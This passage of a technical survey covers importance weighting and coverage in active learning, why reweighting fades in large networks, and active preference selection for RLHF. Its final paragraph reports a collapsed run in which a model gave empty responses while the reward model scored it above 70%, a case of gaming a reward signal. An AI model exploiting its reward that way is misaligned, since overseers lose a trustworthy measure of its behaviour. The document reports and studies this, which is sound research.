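The same problem occurs when the learner never tries certain actions. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study systems such as recommenders, which choose an action for each user and see the reward only for that action. To evaluate a new policy on the old system's logs, one weights each reward by how much more often the new policy would choose that action. Sachdeva et al. prove that if the old system never took some actions, the weighted estimate is off by exactly the expected reward that the new policy would get from those actions.

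In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, and a good policy has an average reward of −0.1 while a bad one has −0.7. If the bad policy chooses unlogged actions 60% of the time and each earns −1, the estimate leaves out −0.6 of its average. Its estimated average is then also −0.1, so the two policies appear equally good even with infinite data. Sachdeva and colleagues consider three remedies: forbidding unlogged actions, filling in predicted rewards for them, and considering only policies that rarely choose them. They found the last especially effective. None recovers the missing rewards, although the predicted rewards will be accurate if unlogged actions resemble logged ones.

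### What the correction costs

A positive floor avoids this bias but makes the estimate noisier. According to *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, the learner needs at most 2/pₘᵢₙ² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning in the worst case, which is a factor of 200 for a floor of 0.1. An input with selection probability p contributes a weight of 1/p, but only a fraction p of the time, so the variance of its term is at most 1/p. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* uses this fact to derive an error bound in which the amount of data needed grows roughly with 1/pₘᵢₙ instead of 1/pₘᵢₙ², so a floor of 0.1 increases it by a factor on the order of 10.

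The 2008 experiments set a floor of 0.1 on the probability of selecting an example. Ten decision trees were trained on the first tenth of the data, and the probability rose above the floor where the trees disagreed. On five benchmark datasets, the learner requested between 40% and 82% of the labels. Compared with a tree trained on all the labels, its error was within one percentage point on four datasets and three points lower on the fifth.

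Large weights can still do harm. In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) constructed data with two dense clusters surrounded by a sparse ring of points with the opposite labels. A linear learner selected the examples used to train a more flexible classifier. With 1,000 unlabeled inputs available, the classifier's error was 3.7%, compared with 2.3% after random sampling. In many runs, a single ring point with a large weight distorted the result. But they found this effect hard to produce deliberately, and simpler classifiers did not have this problem on the same data.

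Weights also do not add information. Five labels from B with weight 10 count as much as 50 ordinary labels, but the learner still has only five examples to learn from. In another experiment, van Tulder and Loog placed two large clusters between two small ones that each held 1% of the data. The linear learner concentrated its selection on the boundary between the large clusters, because it could not have classified the small ones correctly anyway. A more flexible classifier could have classified them correctly. But with small samples, it did worse when trained on the selected data than on random data, even with correct weights, because the selection included too few examples from the small clusters.

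Misspecification limits how many labels any active learner can save. Let η be the error of the best available hypothesis, ε the excess error allowed, and d the VC dimension. The 2008 paper proves that for some distributions, every active learner needs on the order of dη²/ε² labels. Passive learning needs on the order of dη/ε², so if the best hypothesis errs on 10% of inputs, active learning could reduce the number of labels to roughly a tenth at best. The proof uses one common input with an obvious label and d − 1 rare inputs whose labels are nearly random. An active learner can stop requesting labels for the common input, but it must request many for each rare one to find out which label is more likely.

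For a long time it was unclear whether active learning could always achieve this saving, because earlier upper bounds included another factor, the disagreement coefficient, which can be large enough to cancel the saving. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) presents an algorithm that removes this factor from the leading term of the bound for every set of hypotheses. Active learning therefore has a provable advantage in every misspecified problem when ε is small, though the advantage is slight when η is large.

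### Average loss and loss in one region

All of these guarantees concern the average loss over all inputs. A hypothesis that is wrong on every input in a region with 0.1% of the mass has an average loss only 0.001 higher than one that is right there and identical elsewhere. Theorem 1 rules out the wrong one only if the error in each estimate is below 0.0005. With 1,000 hypotheses, 95% confidence and a floor of 0.1, this requires

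T = 2(ln 1,000 + ln 40)/(0.1² · 0.0005²) ≈ 8.5 billion

inputs, of which the learner would label at least 850 million. Labeling every input reduces the number of inputs to about 85 million. So does keeping the floor at 0.1 but making the region ten times as common, as with the Welsh requests.

The learner may need far less data than the theorem requires. If two hypotheses differ only in this region and the labels are noise-free, one label from the region is enough to tell them apart. With a floor of 0.1, the learner gets such a label once in 10,000 draws on average, and within 30,000 draws with 95% probability. The theorem's requirement is higher because it allows for noise in every label and for errors elsewhere that could hide a difference of 0.001.

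A developer who already knows the region can check it with far fewer labels. By the usual bound for random samples, about 530 labels from the region are enough to estimate the error of all 1,000 hypotheses there to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on how rare the region is, provided the developer can find enough inputs from it.

More data does not help if the best available hypothesis is wrong in some region, as the better threshold is wrong in the left half of C. Avoiding such mistakes requires a more flexible set of hypotheses or a different objective.

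One such objective is to minimize the error in the worst of several groups that the developer has named in advance. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, show that a learner with this goal can no longer skip inputs on which all the surviving hypotheses agree. In their example, two classifiers disagree on half of the inputs in each of two groups. On those inputs, the first classifier errs 25% of the time in group 1 and 33% in group 2, while the second errs 34% of the time in group 1 and never in group 2. The first therefore seems slightly better, with a worst-group error of 33% rather than 34%. But where the classifiers agree, both make no mistakes in group 1 and err half the time in group 2. Over all inputs, the first classifier's error is 12.5% in group 1 and 41.7% in group 2, and the second's is 17% and 25%, so the second's worst-group error is lower by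 almost 17 points.

Loss-weighting gives a selection probability of zero to inputs on which all the remaining classifiers agree. This is harmless for average loss, because shared mistakes don't affect which classifier is better, but they do affect which group has the highest error rate. Rittler and Chaudhuri therefore also label a random sample of these inputs in each group. This takes fairly few labels, because the classifiers' agreement means the learner has to estimate only one error rate per group.

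*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) proves that some such labels are unavoidable. If there are k groups, the lowest achievable worst-group error is ν, and the learner may exceed it by at most ε, then a learner that must return one of the given hypotheses can need on the order of kν/ε² labels when ν is at least 8ε. For 10 groups, an error of 10% and an excess of 1 percentage point, that is 10,000 labels, up to a constant factor. The requirement disappears when ν is very small compared with ε.

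Both papers assume that the learner can draw inputs from each group separately. If inputs from all groups instead arrive in a single stream, the known bounds for passive learning grow in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share, which means a factor of 1,000 for a region with 0.1% of the probability mass.

### Sampling by cluster

Without a list of groups, a learner can look for structure in the unlabeled inputs. Dasgupta and Hsu start with a hierarchical clustering, a tree that divides the data into smaller and smaller clusters. Their learner begins with one cluster containing all the data. It repeatedly picks a cluster, labels a few random inputs from it and updates a confidence interval for the share of each label. When the labels show that the smaller clusters inside a cluster are purer, the learner splits it into those clusters. At the end, it gives every input the majority label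 of its cluster.

This method needs no importance weights on individual labels, because it samples at random within each cluster and can weight each cluster's error rate by the cluster's known share of the data. If some division of the data into m clusters puts almost all points with the same label together in each cluster, the number of labels needed grows only slightly faster than m, even when the learner samples each cluster in proportion to its size.

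To save more labels, the learner can pick a cluster with probability proportional to its size times an upper bound on the error of its majority label. It then requests few labels from large clusters that look pure. Dasgupta and Hsu warn against ignoring these clusters completely, because they may turn out to be mixed. Under their rule, the chance of picking a cluster that looks pure is roughly proportional to its size divided by the number of labels it already has, so the learner keeps sampling it, but less and less often.

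This rule can also waste samples. Suppose two clusters are equally large, one with 5% minority labels and the other with 50%. The learner samples the second ten times as often. If dividing the second never makes it purer, but dividing the first would remove all its errors, random sampling does better. Dasgupta and Hsu show that the loss is limited, because either the learner samples the clusters that still need dividing at least half as often as random sampling would, or its current error is already at most about twice that of the division it is compared with, apart from sampling error.

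Sampling by cluster can find rare regions much faster than uniform sampling. Dasgupta and Hsu tested this on 43,500 records from the Statlog Shuttle dataset, which has seven classes, the smallest making up 0.014% of the data, or about six records. Random sampling needed more than 8,000 labels on average to find at least one example of every class, while their method needed 880 because it soon identified the large pure clusters and requested labels from other clusters instead.

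The benefit depends on whether the clusters match the labels. When Dasgupta and Hsu clustered newsgroup posts by raw word counts, the clusters were poor, so they had to try other representations, such as a mixture of topics for each post. If a rare region lies inside a large cluster with otherwise uniform labels, the first labels from the cluster may well miss it, and the learner then samples the cluster less often because it looks pure.

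## Why reweighting does less in large neural networks

Importance weights matter in the four-group example because a single threshold cannot fit both B and the left half of C, so the weights affect which mistakes the learner makes. A large neural network can often fit every label it receives. When it does, there are no mistakes to trade off, and weighting some inputs more heavily may change little. Experiments published between 2019 and 2021 found this repeatedly, and later work has clarified when it happens. Below, "weights" means importance weights, and "parameters" means the adjustable numbers inside a network.

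### Correcting an actively chosen sample

Active learning with neural networks usually draws from a fixed pool and never labels the same point twice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, worked out the weights for this setting. Suppose the learner labels M of N points, and qₘ is the probability with which it picked the m-th one from those still unlabeled. Multiplying the m-th loss Lₘ by 1/(Nqₘ) is not enough, because points that already have labels cannot come up again and so drop out of the estimate. The plain unbiased risk estimator (PURE) puts them back by averaging the terms

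aₘ = Lₘ/(Nqₘ) + (L₁ + … + Lₘ₋₁)/N

over all M queries. On average, the first part equals what the unlabeled points contribute to the pool's average loss. The second part is the contribution of the points labeled earlier, so each term has the right expected value.

Early points enter more of these terms than late ones. If the learner labels 50 of 100 points uniformly at random, PURE gives the first a weight of 1.49 and the last a weight of 0.51. The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) combines the same terms in proportions that remove this imbalance:

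R_LURE = (1/M) Σ vₘLₘ, where vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1].

Under uniform sampling, (N − m + 1)qₘ is 1, so every weight is 1. With a pool of 10,000 and a budget of 1,000 labels, the first point's weight is about 0.19 if its selection probability was ten times the uniform probability, and about 9.1 if it was a tenth of the uniform probability. With a budget of 5,000, these weights are 0.55 and 5.5, and both reach 1 when the learner labels the whole pool. Like the earlier estimators, LURE is unbiased only if every unlabeled point has a positive selection probability.

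Farquhar and colleagues first checked the estimators on models with fixed parameters. The ordinary average overstated the loss because active learning picks hard points, and PURE and LURE removed this error. They then trained models on the weighted losses and got opposite results for small and large models.

The small model was a straight line fitted to a wavy curve. Its pool had 101 points, five of them in an outlying cluster, and the selection rule favored points far from those already labeled. Without weights, the outlying points pulled the line away from the best fit to the whole pool. With either set of weights, the line came close to that fit after a few labels, on average over 1,000 runs.

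The large model was a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its roughly 80,000 parameters. It classified handwritten digits from a pool with 100 times as many zeros as nines and random labels on 10% of the training images. LURE's weights slightly worsened test loss and accuracy, even though LURE estimated the loss of a fixed network without bias and with no more variance than the ordinary average. The result was also slightly worse on images of clothing and on a balanced set of digits, and about the same with a different approximation to the Bayesian network. The differences were small compared with the spread between runs.

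### Does overfitting cancel the bias?

Farquhar and colleagues explain the split by a second error, overfitting bias. A model fits its training data better than new data, so its training loss understates its true loss. They measure the gap as

B = r − R_LURE(θ*),

where θ* stands for the trained parameters and r for the true average loss. Using LURE in this formula leaves out the error due to active selection. That error has the opposite sign, since hard points make the loss look too high. If overfitting lowered the training loss by 0.2 and hard points raised it by 0.2, removing only the second error would leave the estimate further from the truth.

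The measured biases fit this account. For the straight line, overfitting bias was small compared with selection bias. For the network trained on digits, the two were similar in size and opposite in sign, and on clothing images overfitting bias was much larger. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that active selection can accidentally regularize a model, meaning that it limits overfitting. They still recommend LURE for evaluating a finished model, where no further training can cause overfitting.

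*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested the explanation on networks that overfit less. A depth uncertainty network predicts at several depths and averages the predictions according to how well each depth explains the data. Its prior favors shallow depths, which keeps the predictions simple while labels are few. Across 40 repetitions on regression datasets, these networks showed less overfitting bias than networks with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. Murray and colleagues judged that selection bias was larger than overfitting bias on at least some datasets (one sentence in the paper states the reverse, apparently by mistake). LURE should then have helped, as it did with the straight line, but test loss was practically the same with and without it.

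The cancellation account also has a logical gap, because two errors can cancel in the value of the training loss without improving the trained parameters. Adding a constant to the loss, for example, changes its value but not which parameters minimize it. Murray and colleagues hypothesize instead that weights reduce bias but make the trained model vary more from sample to sample, and that these effects roughly offset each other. The lower variance that Farquhar and colleagues measured does not refute this hypothesis, because they measured it for fixed parameters, and a trained network's parameters change with the sample.

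### The effect of weights fades during training

Two years earlier, Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had found a more basic reason why weights might do nothing. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, weighting the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes over the data, that number was no longer clearly related to the weights. For each of the 17 weightings, they combined nine runs by majority vote. On a typical test image, 82% of these 17 combined models gave the same label. Single runs that differed only in random seed agreed 78% of the time.

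The reason is visible with two data points on a line, a − at x = −1 and a + at x = 1. Let the classifier compute a score ax + c, with its boundary where the score is zero, at x = −c/a. Give the + point a weight w and use the exponential loss, which behaves like the usual logistic loss once a point is well classified. The total loss is

w·e^(−u) + e^(−v), with u = a + c and v = a − c,

where u and v measure how confidently the classifier gets each point right. Gradient descent from a = c = 0 in very small steps gives u = ln(1 + 2wt) and v = ln(1 + 2t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. The boundary is therefore at −(u − v)/(u + v). With equal weights it stays at 0. With w = 100 it moves as follows:

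| Training time t | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.96 |
| 1 | −0.66 |
| 100 | −0.30 |
| 10,000 | −0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 |

Both points are on the correct side throughout, so the training error is zero in every row. The weight never adds more than ln 100, about 4.6, to the difference u − v. The sum u + v keeps growing, because the classifier can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, so the boundary drifts back toward the midpoint. This is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest points on either side. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a shorter argument for why the boundary ends up there. Giving a point a weight of 100 is equivalent to including 100 copies of it, and copying a point does not change which boundary is farthest from the data.

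The example also shows why some kinds of regularization preserve the effect of reweighting. If a penalty on large parameters held a at 3, the best boundary would stay at −(ln 100)/6, or −0.77, however long training lasted. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty preserved some of the effect in their networks, but that dropout, which does not limit parameter size, did not. The strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights affect the result, even though it is unrelated to the selection probabilities the weights are meant to correct.

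### What later work found

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that linear classifiers trained on separable data approach the maximum-margin boundary for any bounded weights. The remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, as slowly as in the table. They proved a related result for a class of nonlinear networks with a vanishingly small penalty. If no linear boundary separates the data, the weights do help determine the final classifier. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends this kind of analysis to weights that change during training and eventually settle, which is closer to what an adaptive rule would produce.

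Wang and colleagues attributed the fading effect of weights to the exponential loss, which falls so fast that a constant factor soon hardly matters. If the loss instead falls like 1/z as confidence z grows, the boundary in the two-point example settles at about −0.65 rather than returning to the middle. In their experiments on images with unbalanced classes or groups, a weighted loss of this type raised test accuracy by as much as 9% over weighted cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. In their theory, the preferred weights were the cube of the usual ratio, so even where weights work in such models, one divided by the selection probability may not be the best weight.

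A similar adjustment appears when a model is large but cannot quite separate its data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied retraining only the last layer of a network, with d adjustable parameters and n examples. For a simple model of the data with squared loss, they derived the weight that equalizes the error of a rare class with share π and a common one:

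ρ = (1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ), where δ = d/n.

If the smaller class makes up a share π = 0.2 of the data and the model has δ = 0.2 parameters per example, the usual weight ratio is 4, but the formula gives 7. If δ is at least 2π, no weight equalizes the errors. For a class with a 1% share, the developer therefore needs more than 50 examples per parameter to equalize them. In the paper's experiments on photographs, scarcer data also required larger weights.

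The most recent result concerns the start of training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones only around step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. They also analyzed a simplified network with squared loss, trained on data where common classes are R times as frequent as rare ones. Weights don't change where this network ends up, but they can shorten the delay between learning the first distinction and the last. Without weights, that delay is √R − 1 times the time needed to learn the first. Suitable weights reduce this factor to at most √2 − 1, about 0.41, for any R. At R = 100, the last distinction takes ten times as long as the first without weights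 and about 1.3 times as long with them.

### Which regime RL fine-tuning resembles

These experiments trained classifiers and regression models, so applying their results to RL fine-tuning is an inference. In all of them, reweighting matters to the extent that regions compete for limited model capacity or training time. This criterion can be applied to reward models and policies separately.

Developers commonly train a reward model for only one or a few passes over its comparisons. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to recognize paraphrases. The effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, compared with the three or four passes that were usual at the time. A reward model trained for few passes should therefore still respond to weights. Evidence from pre-training also suggests that a single pass leaves a model far from memorizing its data. In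 *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), removing a standard penalty on large parameters did no harm over one pass but severely degraded ordinary language models trained for 96 passes over a smaller dataset.

*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test on regions in the sense used here, with languages as the regions. It trained translation models on pairs such as English–Czech, with 56 million examples, and English–Romanian, with 600,000, and compared giving the rare pair a larger weight with sampling it more often. The two methods are equivalent if every update uses all the data, and with enough training they reached the same validation loss. With small batches, weighting gave noisier gradients (a variance of 2.25, against 0.62 for frequent sampling) and the model learned more slowly. Frequent sampling sometimes made the model overfit the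 rare pair before it had converged on the common one. Compared with proportional sampling throughout, sampling rare languages heavily at first and proportionally later raised their translation scores by 3.1 points and lowered those of common languages by 0.2 points.

Weights can lose their effect even when labels are noisy. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, their network still separated the data by memorizing the wrong ones, and the effect of the weights faded. If raters disagree about the same comparison, a reward model cannot fit all their answers, but it can still learn the right probability for each comparison. If it is flexible enough to do so everywhere, the weights again make no difference in the long run. Noise therefore preserves their effect only if the model cannot match the preferences in every region, or if training ends before it does.

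RLVR training may return to the same prompt many times, but the policy generates new rollouts on each visit. If the policy always solves or always fails a prompt, the rewards have zero variance and give no gradient, however large the prompt's weight. Reweighting can therefore speed up learning only on prompts with mixed results. The policy update may also use weights to correct for rollouts from a slightly older policy, but these serve a different purpose and have their own limits, such as the rapid loss of effective sample size reported in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

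Many RL recipes also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before RL. This looks like the penalty that preserved the effect of weights in classifiers, but it works differently because it applies prompt by prompt. For a single prompt, the policy maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL measures how far the policy's distribution over responses is from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x)·e^(r(x, y)/β). If a weight multiplies the whole expression, this solution does not change. A policy flexible enough to reach it on every prompt would ignore the weights.

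The outcome changes if the weight multiplies only the reward. Suppose the reference model gives the good answer 10% of the time, the good answer earns 1 and any other earns 0, and β is 0.5. The best policy then gives the good answer about 45% of the time. A weight of 2 on the reward alone raises this to 86%. Besides restoring the balance of the data, such a weight moves the best policy further from the reference model on rarely selected prompts.

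Weights can change the result of language-model fine-tuning. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) reports that without adaptive weights on the target responses, the model's relative preference for those responses kept declining. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), giving more weight to the first tokens of a response improved a method that trains directly on preference pairs. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) treats weighting whole domains as critical for training language models. None of these findings addresses whether weighting each example by one divided by its selection probability repairs a region that an adaptive rule has undersampled.

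### Weights and coverage

Reweighting rebalances the data a learner already has, but it does not improve coverage, because it adds no examples from neglected regions. In the Welsh example, a rule with selection probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5 picks about 5 Welsh requests and 4,950 English ones. Weights of 20 and 2 restore the original proportions exactly, to 100 and 9,900. But if the network can fit all the selected examples, its behavior on the other 95 Welsh requests depends mainly on what it learns from those five and what carries over from English. Raising the Welsh selection probability to 0.5 would give it about 50 Welsh examples.

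When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog images from the training set, the network assigned more test images to the class that remained common. Weights that exactly offset the imbalance did not rebalance the predictions. The modified losses of Wang and colleagues still need coverage, since their theory assumes that the training distribution covers everything that can occur in the test distribution.

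In supervised training, sampling the same examples more often acts like giving them more weight, as Li and colleagues showed. It does not add coverage, and it can lead the model to memorize the few examples it has. RL differs because another visit to a prompt produces new responses and rewards. The policy may find a better answer to one of the five Welsh requests, but it still learns nothing from the 95 it is never trained on.

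The threshold learner needed weights as well as a sampling floor because it could not fit B and C together. For a network that can fit both, the labels the floor brings in from B may be enough without weights. Estimating average performance from the same sample still requires the weights.

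## Choosing which human preferences to collect

Weighting the data cannot make up for labels that nobody collected, so RLHF depends heavily on which comparisons raters see. With a limited labeling budget, a developer must choose which prompts to use and which two responses to compare for each. Developers usually draw the prompts at random from a pool. Active preference learning instead chooses the prompts, the responses or both based on the labels collected so far. In one clear theoretical case, adaptive selection finds a rare region that uniform sampling misses. In experiments, active selection has sometimes needed far fewer labels than random selection and sometimes done no better, but hardly any of these experiments measured results for rare groups.

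### The uncertainty score

Most of the theory describes each response y to a prompt x by a vector of features φ(x, y), such as the activations in the last layer of a pre-trained model, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(x, y) = φ(x, y)ᵀθ. For two responses to the same prompt, let z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater prefers y₁ with probability σ(zᵀθ). The learner estimates θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the labels collected so far most probable.

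Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, summarize the labeled comparisons in a matrix

H = λI + Σ qₛ(1 − qₛ) zₛzₛᵀ,

where qₛ is the estimated probability that the rater prefers the first response in comparison s, and λ is a small positive number. The uncertainty score of a candidate comparison is

b(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The score is proportional to the width of a confidence interval for zᵀθ, the difference in reward between the two responses. It is higher when earlier comparisons covered the direction of z less well. The algorithm, APO, computes the score for every prompt and every pair of responses in the pool, then requests a label for the comparison with the highest score.

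Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the learner has 99 labels from comparisons with z = (1, 0). The version of APO for large models leaves out the factor q(1 − q), so H is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Another comparison with z = (1, 0) scores 0.1, while one with z = (0, 1) scores 1.

Two standard criteria from experimental design lead to this score. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) explains that G-optimal design minimizes the largest uncertainty about any single comparison, while D-optimal design minimizes the volume of the confidence region for θ. In the simplified version of APO, each new label multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + b(z)², so the comparison with the highest score also shrinks that volume the most.

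APO's score does not depend on the predicted outcome of the candidate comparison. Unlike uncertainty sampling, APO therefore gives a high score to a comparison in an unexplored direction even if the current model predicts its outcome with 99% confidence.

### A rare prompt that uniform sampling misses

Das and colleagues prove that uniform sampling can leave one prompt wrongly ranked. Their pool has N prompts, each with the same two possible responses, a and a′. Response a is better for every prompt. There are two features, and the true weights are

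θ* = α(1/2, √3/2).

For N − 1 ordinary prompts, the difference between the responses is z = (1, 0). For the one rare prompt, it is z = (−1/2, √3/2). In both cases zᵀθ* = α/2, so a has the same advantage everywhere. Now suppose the learner draws T prompts uniformly, with T much smaller than N:

1. All T prompts are ordinary with probability (1 − 1/N)ᵀ.
2. Given that, the rater prefers a every time with probability σ(α/2)ᵀ. Das and colleagues set α = 2 ln(N − 1), which makes σ(α/2) equal to 1 − 1/N.
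3. The learner knows that θ is no longer than α. The estimate that best explains T unanimous labels puts this whole length into the first feature, so it is (α, 0).
4. For the rare prompt, the estimated difference in reward is −α/2, and the learner picks a′.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives (1 − 1/N)²ᵀ, which is at least 1 − 2T/N. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the learner has at least a 98% chance of getting the rare prompt wrong. Its estimate for that prompt is also very confident, implying that raters would choose the wrong response 99.99% of the time.

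The learner makes this mistake by extrapolating from the ordinary prompts, which carry no information about the second feature. It leaves that feature's weight at zero and judges the rare prompt by the first feature alone, so it prefers the worse response. A penalty on large weights would have the same effect as the limit on length. Choosing responses adaptively would not help, since each prompt has only two. A method that takes prompts in random order and adapts only the responses would fail in the same way if its budget ran out before it reached the rare prompt.

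APO finds the rare prompt by its second query at the latest. At the start, all comparisons have the same score. If the first label comes from an ordinary prompt, H grows only in the direction (1, 0). In the simplified version with λ = 1, ordinary prompts then score 0.71 and the rare one scores 0.94. APO picks the maximum over the whole pool, so it selects the rare prompt next even though only one prompt in 10,000 has this score.

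Two labels are enough to correct the estimate in this example. The directions (1, 0) and (−1/2, √3/2) are 120 degrees apart. If the rater prefers a in both comparisons, the best estimate of length α lies halfway between these directions, at 60 degrees, which is the direction of θ*. APO's final policy uses the average of all its estimates, so the early, poor estimates matter less as labels accumulate.

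### Why the error shrinks everywhere

Das and colleagues prove that, for any pool that meets their assumptions, APO's largest error over all prompts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. Error here is the suboptimality gap, the difference in true reward between the best response to a prompt and the one the policy picks.

The proof bounds the gap on each prompt by the average, over the T rounds, of the uncertainty score for those two responses times the size of the confidence region. In each round, APO queries the comparison with the highest score, so no other prompt, including rare ones, has a comparison with a higher score. Each query also makes H larger in the direction it tested. With d features, the squared scores of all T queries therefore add up to at most a multiple of κd log T, where κ is a constant. The average score of the queries then falls like √(κd/T), ignoring the logarithm,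 and the bound on the gap falls with it on every prompt.

The constant κ can make this guarantee very weak. It is the largest value of 1/(q(1 − q)) over all comparisons and all the weights under consideration, and it can grow exponentially with the length of θ. In the example with 10,000 prompts, κ is about 100 million, so the factor √(κd/T) falls below the actual gap of 9.2 only after more than two million labels. The theorem therefore does not explain why APO succeeds quickly in the example, which follows from the direct calculation above.

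The comparison with uniform sampling also depends on measuring the worst prompt. The uniform learner in the example is right on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts, and its average gap is only about 0.0009. A few hundred uniform draws would almost always include some of the Welsh requests, which are 1% of the pool. The lower bound applies to regions so rare that uniform sampling is likely to miss them within the labeling budget.

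Zhao and Jun object that the worst-prompt measure ignores how hard a problem is. It also ignores mistakes below the top rank. A reward model that ranks the best of three responses first has a gap of zero even if it puts the other two in the wrong order. The measure still has an advantage over an average for detecting neglect, because an error on a rare prompt counts as much as one on a common prompt.

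### What the features must show

APO can find a rare region only if the features distinguish it from the comparisons that already have labels. Suppose the rare prompt also had z = (1, 0), but raters preferred a′ there. After 99 labels on ordinary prompts, the rare prompt would score 0.1, the same as the others, so APO would not prioritize it. Labeling it would not be enough either, because no weights can favor a on the ordinary prompts and a′ on this one. The problem would be misspecified, as in the four-group example.

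For instance, the last layer of a multilingual model might represent a Welsh request much like its English translation. A selection score based on that layer would then treat the two as near duplicates. This reduces the number of labels needed if raters want the same answer in both languages, but if they want different answers, the collected labels are unlikely to show it.

A different problem arises when the last layer has thousands of features and the learner has only a few hundred labels. Most directions are then still unexplored, so many ordinary comparisons also score high. A rare region gets priority only if its comparisons differ from the labeled ones more than ordinary comparisons do. A comparison with an unusual feature vector may also be of little use, because it may come from a strange prompt that hardly matters to users.

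Das and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of features that are fixed and known in advance. They extend the result to other reward models of limited complexity. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed features with the gradient of the reward implied by the language model being trained, so the score changes as the model learns. Their supporting theorem covers very wide, fully connected networks, and they argue that its conclusions extend to transformers.

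Zhao and Jun question whether a learner should always reduce the widest interval. If an interval lies entirely above zero, the learner already knows which response is better, even if it does not know by how much. They therefore propose the score

D(z) − |zᵀθ̂|,

where D(z) is half the width of the confidence interval and θ̂ is the current estimate. The score is positive only if the interval includes zero. In an example with d separate directions, the reward difference is 1 in all of them except one, where it is a small number ε. Querying the widest interval takes on the order of d/ε² labels, and their score takes d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, up to constants and logarithms.

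Their other algorithm, which plans queries in rounds, is guaranteed to rank every pair in the pool correctly with high probability. The guarantee covers rare prompts too, but it again requires a realizable problem. If the features misrepresent a region, a comparison's interval can lie entirely on the wrong side of zero, and the learner will then stop querying that comparison. The guarantee also requires a final set of labels whose selection did not depend on their outcomes, so the algorithm collects new labels for all the comparisons it chose in its main phase and fits the final model to those.

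Some exploration methods select responses that might have a high reward. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that this approach can waste labels and proposes reducing uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. Its analysis covers a set of responses without prompts, so it cannot show which prompts a learner neglects.

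### Experiments that found no advantage

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran the earliest test on language reward models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned a model with 417 million parameters to predict which of two summaries people prefer. They selected 4,096 of about 93,000 human comparisons, either at random or by one of three active methods. Over five random seeds, none of the active methods significantly outperformed random selection.

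Two of the methods used an ensemble, a group of models whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. In a separate test, this disagreement correlated only weakly with the actual error (0.36 at best). Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained network. They thought the third method, uncertainty sampling, tended to select pairs on which people disagree, where one more label adds little.

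A larger and more recent study, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also favors random selection. It used online direct preference optimization (DPO). Without a separate reward model, DPO trains the policy to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones, measured against a reference model. In the online version, the current policy generates the responses.

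Their active method first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses had the highest entropy, meaning the policy gave those responses low probability on average. For these prompts, it then picked the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implied reward. Oh and colleagues compared this with random selection on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters for 625 steps each, with three random seeds, and used several reward models and GPT-5 models as raters.

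Neither method consistently outperformed the other. Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of 27 combinations of task, rater and model. One cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method and 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that the policy's own responses already provide informative comparisons, so a random sample offers enough variety with almost no added computation.

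Active selection did better in some settings where training could destroy the model's general abilities. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with random selection, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one rater and 12.4 with another. With active selection, it rose by 0.1 points with the first rater and fell by 0.4 with the second. The spread between seeds was larger than the average losses, so the averages reflect collapse in some runs rather than a steady decline. In one collapsed run, the model eventually gave empty responses to all 16 prompts in a sample, while the reward model's estimate of its win rate rose above 70%.

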